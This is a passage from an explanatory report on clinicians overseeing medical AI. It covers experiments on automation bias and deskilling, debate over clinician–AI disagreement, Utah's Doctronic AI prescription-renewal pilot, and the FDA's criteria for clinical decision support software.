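(The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.)

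Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five possible diagnoses, since radiologists who saw almost no explanation rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the reasoning. Some of the advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. Part of it remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but it was not significant in the cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong.

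The result for the list of five is more striking because doctors learn to list alternatives to keep an open mind. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop considering other options because a list of five looks complete.

Citations are another common safeguard. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested citations with CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and shows the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

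Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. When physicians saw no support for CORA's answer in the citations, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When they thought at least one citation supported CORA, they kept it in only 8 of 23 (35%). A cited passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question, and physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

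These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the citations convincing because they already believed the answer. Even so, these physicians had to examine every source before deciding, which is more checking than a busy clinic could expect.

A warning that points to the doubtful case may work better than an explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a second trial by Qazi's group, tested such a warning with 72 physicians trained in AI and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three language models from different families. This group scored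 7.6 points higher than the group without warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect. A natural error could come from a gap in the medical literature that all the models learned from, so the rating models might miss it too.

### Good advice that clinicians ignore

Clinicians also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. In the CORA study, this led to more wrong answers than following bad advice did. Physicians started with a wrong answer and saw a correct one from CORA in 171 decisions, and their final answer was still wrong in 61 of them. Wrong advice led them to give up a correct answer 17 times. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found both errors in the same group of physicians. With one reasoning model, they trusted an incorrect output in 67 cases and distrusted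 a correct one in 37.

The CORA figures give a rough idea of when advice does more good than harm. Physicians adopted correct advice in 64% of the cases where it could help them and followed wrong advice in 35% of the cases where it could hurt them. If those rates held elsewhere, advice would lower average accuracy only if cases where the software is wrong and the physician is right were more than 1.8 times as common as the reverse. An accurate system is therefore likely to help on average even if its reviewers often miss its errors, though it would help some patients and harm others.

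Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' diagnostic performance. They randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 74% with conventional resources and 76% with GPT-4 added, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the conventional group, so the physicians who had access to it missed most of the improvement it could have offered. They had no special training in using it, and the cases were already written up, which suits a language model.

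The results were better for management decisions. In a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians how they would manage patients whose cases unfolded in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that they still did not outperform GPT-4 alone. The extra time may have contributed to the gain, since physicians who pause to read a second opinion also reconsider their own.

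Newer ways of combining clinicians and AI have narrowed the gap between clinicians using AI and the AI alone, but the combination has not outperformed the AI. In *From tool to teammate* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had the clinician and the AI assess each case separately, then the AI summarized where they agreed and disagreed. According to the trial's 2025 preprint, clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the score of either group using AI. The difference between those two groups was not significant either.

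Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues examined why clinicians working with AI so often fall short. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), radiologists estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimates and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The history improved their accuracy, but the AI's estimates did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Its predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when they were confident and reduced it when they were uncertain.

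The researchers found that radiologists made two errors when combining the AI's estimate with their own. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both estimates came from the same image. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9, and a faint shadow on the X-ray triples those odds. The radiologist's estimate should then be 25%. If the AI detects the same shadow and she counts it again, she triples the odds a second time and arrives at 50% without any new evidence.

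Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to divide cases between radiologists and AI. Unless radiologists can correct these errors, the best arrangement gives most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. This is evidence against the usual assumption that adding a human reviewer can only make a system safer. The result agrees with the g-AMIE study, where physicians' edits worsened the AI's diagnoses more often than they improved them. The calculation covers estimating disease on X-rays, but not choosing a treatment or taking responsibility for one. It also requires the software to identify the cases it handles well, and AMIE's confidence ratings in Boston did not do this.

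### Skill after months of routine AI use

A reviewer also has to remain able to do the work herself. Budzyń and colleagues studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Four Polish centers had introduced software that highlights possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors then used it on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and in the three months after.

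Before they began using AI that highlights possible growths, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 examinations performed without the AI. The researchers suspect that doctors who had become used to the highlighting were less attentive when it was absent.

The study was observational and had no comparison centers without the software, so other changes could explain the drop. The doctors were also busier in the later period, when they performed 1,382 colonoscopies, counting those with and without AI. Even with the software on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. AI assistance normally raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the extra work may have hurried the doctors.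 Three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill, although they could lose a habit of attention that quickly. The finding doesn't establish that AI erodes skill, but it is a good reason to run a longer study with a control group.

### When the clinician and the software disagree

Researchers can score a disagreement in an experiment because they know the right answer, but a clinician has to decide how to proceed without knowing it. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss an imaginary 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. The software recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. His physician, Dr. Parker, prefers to give no anticoagulant and watch him closely, partly because the patient is stable and afraid of another bleed.

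Some philosophers argue that Dr. Parker should normally defer to the software if it is at least as accurate as she is. Bjerring and Busch hold that a physician must justify departing from a superior system, although they worry about what deference does to patient-centered care. Pozzi and colleagues reply that accuracy is a poor measure of a treatment recommendation. The software compared the patient with similar patients in its data, but had no information about his fear of bleeding or what Dr. Parker saw at the bedside. She also has to be able to explain the choice to him.

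Many guidelines instead let clinicians overrule the software. Pozzi and colleagues object that these guidelines seldom say when clinicians should do so, and that a physician who simply dismisses a recommendation loses whatever information it contained. They found few documented cases in medicine of harm from overruling a computer, so their example is a roller-coaster crash at a British theme park. The trials by Goh and colleagues and the X-ray experiment now provide better evidence that people fail to use good advice, though this evidence comes from tests rather than patient care.

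Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a second physician must give an opinion whenever the software contradicts the first. This may delay treatment in an emergency, and the second physician may suggest a third option. The rule also requires no second opinion when the physician and the software agree, though both may be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues cite other researchers' term for this, "false confirmation".

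Pozzi and colleagues propose asking what the disagreement is about. The physician and the software may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or disagree about how much a bleed matters compared with a clot. Dr. Parker may accept that the clot is there and still assign a higher value to H, the harm of treatment in the treatment threshold. She could then repeat a test, talk to the patient again or choose a short course of anticoagulants. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should settle every disagreement.

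This is persuasive for disputes about treatment, but a compromise is not safer just because it lies between two proposals. A short course could still cause a bleed and might also leave the clot undertreated. Many diagnoses, moreover, are questions of fact, and a hospital can reasonably set a default way to answer them. German breast screening, for example, uses consensus conferences, which don't require anyone to work out a theory of the disagreement first. A hospital could set a similar default for factual disputes with software and leave disputes about values to the physician and patient.

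### What makes a review useful

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* states that a nominal human in the loop is not enough when clinicians can't reliably detect errors, lack time to question the output or face too many recommendations. The experiments suggest more specific conditions under which human oversight is not enough.

A reviewer contributes most when she has independent information. In the X-ray experiment, the patient's history improved radiologists' estimates, but the AI's opinion did not. A physician who has examined the patient can catch errors that someone who only rereads the software's input text cannot. Forming an opinion before seeing the software's doesn't fully protect against its errors. Physicians in the CORA study did this and still gave up most of their correct answers when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. Forming an opinion first may also make the software's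 suggestions less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards.

Reviewers also need time, but time alone won't be enough. The physicians in Qazi's study had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far more than most reviewers get, and many still missed the planted errors. Clinicians in the management trial spent two extra minutes per case, which is a better guide for planning because it suggests that using AI advice well can add work. A hospital that counts on AI to shorten every consultation may take away the time reviewers need to find mistakes.

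The least experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were the easiest to mislead, so junior doctors are a poor choice as sole reviewers, although they are often the ones on duty at night. General training in AI doesn't solve this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites research suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models after such training. But Qazi's physicians had taken a 20-hour course, so learning to use good advice may not teach a doctor to recognize bad advice. Regular sessions without AI would let a hospital check whether its staff can still do the work.

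A reviewer must be free to refuse an AI's recommendation. Participants in these experiments could do so without consequence, so the results probably overstate how often clinicians would refuse at work. There, accepting an order may take one click, while refusing it may require a written reason and a conversation with a manager. If a hospital adopted Bjerring and Busch's view that physicians must justify departing from the software, physicians would have an incentive to agree with it whenever they were unsure. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* reports Dratsch's suggestion that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. That seems fair only if they are accountable for accepting advice as well as refusing it.

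Finally, reviewers need to find out what happened to the patient. A radiologist who clears a scan and never hears that the patient was diagnosed with cancer a year later cannot learn how much to trust the software. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes how hospitals can use clinicians' edits, overrides and rejections as evidence about a system's performance. Hospitals need to compare these records with patient outcomes, because the override rate would be low both if the software were excellent and if nobody were checking it.

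Few hospitals appear to have organized this kind of feedback. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil writes that oversight "vanishes" at that point, but the review doesn't establish this, because hospitals may do things that published studies don't mention. The guidance that hospitals follow has the same gap. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 publications on developing and evaluating clinical AI and found no framework that suggested involving clinicians in monitoring after launch. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their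 AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for declining performance.

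## Prescription renewal by AI in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service that questions patients and decides whether they should stay on a drug. Physicians approve each renewal at first, but the plan is for them to check only some renewals afterwards. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), no other state had approved a program in which AI legally takes part in medical decisions about renewals.

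### What the state allows

Utah has a "regulatory sandbox", a program in which the state suspends certain rules so that a company can test AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains Doctronic's terms. State officials and the company signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title still calls it a draft. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The service was still open in November 2026, according to Azra Bihorac's article *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

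Under the agreement, the state's licensing division does not enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against the software as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. Federal law, privacy law and patients' right to sue still apply. The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. It may renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190, which excludes controlled substances. The list includes vitamin C and melatonin, as well as metformin for diabetes, sertraline for depression, and apixaban and rivaroxaban, two anticoagulant tablets that doctors prescribe for lung clots.

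Suppose a man who has taken apixaban since a lung clot is running out of tablets. He opens Doctronic's website, confirms that he is in Utah and submits a selfie and a photo of his ID, as Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes. He also photographs the pill bottle, and the software checks that his name is on the label. It then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a shared database that covers about 95% of pharmacies, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). If his doctor has changed the dose, his case goes to a physician.

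Next, he answers the software's questions about why he takes the drug, whether it is working and whether he has side effects. He also reports his other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses, and whether he has had the blood tests he needs. The software compares his answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates the case to a physician, who decides. He can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist who receives the order can see that it came from an AI system and may send it back to one of Doctronic's physicians.

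Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fortune (2026) that the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes. The company charges $4 per renewal and offers a free video visit to patients the AI does not clear, according to Medical Economics (2026). The company says the $4 covers checking identity and retrieving records, although the agreement states that patients will not pay for verification.

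### Three phases of review

The agreement has physicians withdraw in stages.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians do | Level of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | A2 |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Review every renewal afterwards | A3 |
| Three | All later patients | Review 5–10% of renewals each month | A3 |

Physicians also decide escalated cases in every phase. The levels come from the A0 to A4 scale of software authority. Moving from Phase One to Phase Two replaces a human in the loop with supervision after the fact. Even Phase Three stays below A4, because the software cannot adjust a patient's treatment.

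News reports describe the phases differently. Fortune and Medical Economics report that physicians must approve the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and Nonalgorithmic adds that they review the next 1,000 in each class after they are issued. The drug list has at least nine classes, so physicians would have to approve more than 2,000 renewals before the software worked alone in all of them. This per-class rule also fits events better, because Phase One was still running months after the launch, when the service had probably passed 250 patients. The state can amend the plan in writing. The second phase is also uncertain, because Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard than reviewing every one.

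That article, from about August 2026, is also the latest clear evidence of the pilot's phase, which was still Phase One. A month earlier, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Doctronic was therefore an A2 system that summer, and any results up to that point describe software used under physician oversight.

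The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum score. The state can end the pilot at any time if the results are poor. Otherwise, the company advances to the next phase by processing enough patients.

Phase Three would protect few individual patients. If the AI approved 1,000 renewals a month and 30 were doubtful, a 5–10% sample would include one to three of those. Over several months, the sampled cases might be enough to show that the system was getting worse.

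### Where the 97% comes from

When the state announced the program in January, a spokesperson told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. The figure appears to come from a study that Doctronic's founders co-wrote and the company cited in its proposal. In 500 remote urgent care visits, the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's 99.2% of the time, though its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. People usually seek urgent care for a new complaint, so the study did little to test whether the AI can tell when someone should stop a long-term drug.

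The company now cites 97% agreement with doctors, which comes from the pilot itself. Fierce Healthcare reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two approved. For every 100 requests, that comes to roughly this:

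| AI's decision | Physicians' response | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician approved | 66 |
| Renew | Only the second physician approved | 4 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 2 |
| Escalate | Agreed that escalation was appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Considered it overly cautious | 9 |

The 97% figure is therefore 70 of the 72 renewals that the AI recommended, and it excludes the 28 requests that the AI escalated. Across all 100 requests, the AI and the first physician agreed on 85.

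Using a second physician also raises the figure. The second physician reviewed only renewals that the first had not approved, so the review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. Two physicians who each approved 91% of renewals at random, without reading them, would score 99% on this measure. There is a reasonable case for a second opinion, since doctors often disagree with each other, but 91% is the better estimate of how often one doctor would have approved the AI's recommendation.

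All these reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Like the physicians who reviewed AMIE's notes, they depended on the information the AI had gathered. They also knew what the AI had recommended, which creates a risk of automation bias.

On October 22, 2026, the public radio station KUER published more figures, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Physicians were still approving every renewal for most of that time, so "completed" does not necessarily mean that the software acted alone.

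Fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests is at most 26%, far below the 72% of cases in which the AI had recommended renewal. The two percentages probably have different denominators. If the 72% covers only requests that reached a decision, and if that rate held through September, the AI decided at most about 830 requests. The other 1,500 or so would have ended earlier, perhaps because the patient gave up, failed the identity check or wanted a drug that was not on the list. In that case, the pilot has so far provided much less access than you would expect from the number of requests.

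In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. If the reviewed renewals are the ones the AI completed, that is more than 2% of them, close to the 3% in the earlier data. Most of the 2,317 requests never led to an AI renewal, so dividing by all of them would give a misleadingly low 0.6%.

The company intends to reduce the opposite error, unnecessary escalation. Its other co-founder, the physician Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases where reviewers had considered it overly cautious. In the figures above, those cases outnumber the renewals that neither physician approved by about four to one. But an unnecessary escalation means a delay and perhaps a video visit for the patient, whereas a bad renewal of an anticoagulant can cause a serious bleed. The right balance between the two errors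 therefore differs from drug to drug, and a single setting would suit few of the 190 drugs.

### Agreement with doctors and patients' health

Even perfect agreement would show only that the AI makes the same choices as the doctors who reviewed it. Patients may still be worse off if those doctors often renew drugs that people should have stopped, or if both the doctor and the software lack important information. To find out whether they are, researchers would have to follow the patients and compare their missed doses, side effects and hospital admissions with those of similar people who renewed their prescriptions another way.

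For the same reason, the company's report of no adverse events is weak evidence. Doctronic must report harms it learns of, but a patient who ends up in an emergency department may never tell the company. Even if none of 600 patients was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1 in 200.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its web page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. It also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Physicians may therefore reduce their oversight before anyone knows whether the service helps. The health law scholar Michelle Mello objected that no independent evaluation was planned, in a commentary summarized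 in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since started one that relies on ten volunteer clinicians, according to Nonalgorithmic.

### Is a renewal a repeat or a new decision?

In its proposal, Doctronic calls renewals "repetitive administrative tasks" and notes that clinicians often approve them without speaking to the patient. The state also classes them as administrative work on its web page. Many renewals fit this description. For example, someone who has taken the same allergy tablet for ten years gains little from another appointment.

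Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises on the licensing of doctors, sees a renewal as a new judgment that the treatment still suits the patient. Its members learned of the agreement only after the service had started. In a letter of April 20, 2026, the board asked the state to suspend the pilot (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of the board's 14 physicians signed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. They warned that people who keep refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The board's chair, the family physician Alan Smith, said in an Associated Press story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed.

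The treatment threshold helps separate easy renewals from hard ones. A renewal relies on an earlier weighing of benefit and harm, so automating it is safe only if neither has changed much. For the man taking apixaban, a new stomach ulcer would raise the risk of harm. The benefit also changes as the danger from the original clot passes and the drug's purpose becomes preventing another. Whether to continue at that point depends partly on how bad he considers a bleed compared with a clot. If the software asks only whether he is well and has no side effects, he may stay on the drug for years without anyone offering him that choice.

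The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the board that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that, according to officials, several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch and suggested many changes, but the officials did not disclose the reviewers' overall conclusions. Smith told KUER he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths". The state has since set up a working group with the board. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

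### Access to care and access to records

The best argument for the pilot is that many people in Utah have no doctor to renew their prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The number of primary care physicians per head fell by 14% between 2020 and 2024, according to preliminary figures from OPLR, the state office that reviews professional licensing. Without an AI renewal, someone who takes blood pressure tablets but has no doctor may go untreated.

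The memorandum also cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the US. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these, because many people stop taking a drug due to side effects or because they don't think they need it. Pavelle attributes about 30% of nonadherence to difficulties in getting a prescription, but that figure includes people who can't afford their medicine, and easier renewals would not make it affordable.

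The memorandum's main question is whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's health record. At the time, the software relied on the patient's answers and on Surescripts, which shows what drugs pharmacies have dispensed. A health record can also contain blood test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and a note that a specialist has stopped the drug. The state considered three options:

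- Require either access to the record or a free telehealth visit before the AI may renew anything.
- Recommend both to patients, and record the reason if they decline.
- Leave the pilot as it is.

It chose the second option, arguing that a strict requirement would shut out some of the people the service is meant to help. It also argued that other renewals are made with no more information. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refills from a queue with little review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never met. In Utah, a pharmacist can provide an emergency refill without a doctor's approval.

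These comparisons are a fair description of ordinary care, which falls well short of the board's ideal. But a pharmacist's emergency refill usually covers a short gap until the patient can reach a doctor, while Doctronic may supply 90 days at a time and then renew. The state also concedes that an emergency physician who lacks the record can at least examine the patient. Past test results matter most in long-term treatment.

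The other reason for choosing the second option is less convincing. The state argues that a health record would add little because the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine blood tests. But the list includes metformin, and the state cites kidney tests for people on metformin as an example of what a record can add. The list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors set by blood tests. The same memorandum proposes that Doctronic have recent laboratory results on file before it renews the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel.

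Its proposals for particular drugs are better than its general argument. For those three drugs, the software would ask the patient about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90 to check kidney function and whether the drug was still needed. The man on apixaban would then have the conversation that an ordinary renewal leaves out. The state also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the Associated Press reported in July that a drug of this kind was off the list.

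### A rule needs data to work on

Once physicians stop approving each renewal, escalation is the remaining safeguard. Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues criticized it in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, they found no evidence in public documents that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes, and argued that its rules cannot escalate a case based on data it lacks.

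Suppose a woman takes metformin, and a blood test last month showed that her kidneys were failing. A rule that sends patients with poor kidney function to a physician would protect her if the software had the result. The agreement requires the software to ask whether she has had the test, but her answer won't reveal the result if the clinic has not yet called her. She will truthfully say that she has had the test and feels well, and there will be no reason for the software to escalate her case.

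Her case would look easy, so the software could assign high confidence to a wrong decision. A physician who reviewed it, before the renewal or in a later sample, would see the same reassuring answers. The nurse who answers sepsis alerts can miss errors in a similar way. To find such errors, someone would have to compare renewals with patients' full records. The ten volunteers could do this for a sample if patients agreed.

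Patients may also lie to the system. Outside researchers reported flaws in Doctronic's public chatbot that persisted after they told the company, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The renewal service has separate safeguards. The state accepts that deliberate attacks could exploit weaknesses but considers harm to typical users unlikely, partly because the software cannot dispense controlled drugs. This seems right, since few people have a reason to lie to get more blood pressure tablets. Honest patients who have incomplete information are a bigger concern.

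### Who answers for a bad renewal?

Suppose the man on apixaban has developed an ulcer, the software renews his tablets in Phase Three, and he bleeds. If his own doctor had renewed them, he could complain to her licensing board or sue her, and her insurer would pay. With Doctronic, five parties share responsibility.

Doctronic is the obvious party to hold liable. The agreement makes it fully responsible for operating and monitoring the service, and preserves every legal remedy for people it harms. But in its terms of service, the company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its memorandum, the state objected that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgment, and proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. According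 to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues still found a cap in August, and a clause requiring individual arbitration instead of a lawsuit.

Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI. Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet decided who is liable in AI malpractice cases, mostly because no one has asked them to. The maker of the autonomous eye-screening software publicly accepted liability for its results, and Doctronic has an even stronger reason to do so because its software can give patients a drug without anyone examining them first.

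In Phase One, the physician who approves a renewal makes a decision she can explain, but in the later phases, a physician's name may appear on a prescription she has never seen. The agreement protects her from professional discipline if she only lends her name and has no contact with the patient. It would be unfair to punish her for an error she had no chance to catch. But patients would lose the assurance, normally provided by a prescriber's license, that someone has taken responsibility for the drug.

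Utah chose the safeguards and can stop the pilot, so the state is politically accountable for whether they are adequate. It has shifted the legal risk to Doctronic, which must cover claims against the agencies involved. Perrone reports that the five-member board overseeing the program consists of AI specialists, none of whom is a doctor.

The pharmacist can refuse a suspicious order and may notice that another doctor has prescribed a drug that interacts with apixaban, but she is unlikely to know about an ulcer. The patient provides most of the information, but he can't be expected to know which facts matter unless the software prompts him for them. He may also struggle to prove what went wrong. Doctronic must log each decision, but the agreement exempts it from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

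The doctor who first prescribed apixaban may know about the ulcer, but the workflow in the agreement has no step for telling her about the renewal. Sending her a message would take little effort, and she could then object before the next supply ran out. This would not help patients who have no regular doctor.

### First prescriptions for acne

Utah expanded its experiments while the evidence from Doctronic was still limited. In March 2026, it granted Legion Health a waiver to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, such as SSRI antidepressants. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that in October the state announced more pilots, including one in physical therapy after childbirth, and brought in outside evaluators. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI as participants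 and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

Nolla Health's pilot goes furthest because its AI issues first prescriptions, including for acne. Lund (2026) reports in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* that the company plans to introduce it in three stages. Doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), so the software has no more authority than Doctronic's had in Phase One.

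But Nolla's software has a harder task than Doctronic's. When Doctronic renews a drug, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment, and the patient has taken the drug without obvious problems. Nolla's software has to identify the condition and choose a drug for someone who may never have used it. Acne is a sensible place to start because it is visible and rarely urgent. However, some acne drugs can harm a fetus, so the reviewing doctor has to check more than the diagnosis.

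Doctronic's founders told Fortune that they also hoped to offer new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, in low-risk cases, and Pavelle mentioned strep throat to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Mello considers most of the drugs in the current pilot low-risk but warns of "scope creep", in which approval for one limited use of AI quickly leads to many others. Doctronic's results can't justify letting the AI write first prescriptions, since every patient in the pilot already had a prescription from a clinician.

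## Where regulators and the medical profession place the human decision

Utah agreed not to enforce its licensing rules against one company so that the company's software could renew prescriptions. In the rest of the US, the FDA regulates clinical software as a product, while the states regulate who may practice medicine. Neither set of rules classifies software by whether it predicts, diagnoses, recommends or acts.

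### The FDA's four criteria

In US law, software meant to help diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device. Congress exempted some of it in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns and signals from devices such as heart monitors.
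2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

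Software that qualifies can be sold without the FDA reviewing its accuracy. Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, and it doesn't always need a clinician to approve each result. For example, the autonomous eye-screening software fails the first criterion because it analyzes photographs, but the FDA authorized it after reviewing a trial.

The first two criteria concern the software's input, and the boundary depends partly on how often someone takes a measurement. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids can be exempt, but software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate readings cannot, because the FDA counts those readings as a pattern. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two.

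### A single recommendation instead of a list

Exempt software may give a professional a list of options, ranked or unranked. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a single answer was a device. Covington (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency was imposing conditions that Congress had not written into the law.

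The January 2026 guidance still states that a "specific" output or directive fails the third criterion, but it adds that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the change significant but a bit confusing. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* points out that such software is technically still a regulated product. The FDA could therefore start enforcing the rules without asking Congress.

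Without the exception, software would have to list the usual tablets beside heparin for a pregnant woman with a lung clot, even though those tablets could harm the fetus. Longer lists also don't reliably make doctors more careful, as Spitzer and colleagues found with radiologists.

But the exception will be hard to apply. National Law Review notes that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. The answer can differ from patient to patient, but a company needs to know its product's status before selling it. Software with no record of the pregnancy might also present the tablets as the only appropriate choice, and the doctor would see no second option to make her hesitate.

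### How a small change makes software a device

The FDA illustrates the exception with pairs of similar programs. It intends to enforce the device rules only for the second program in each pair.

| Rules not enforced | Rules enforced | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
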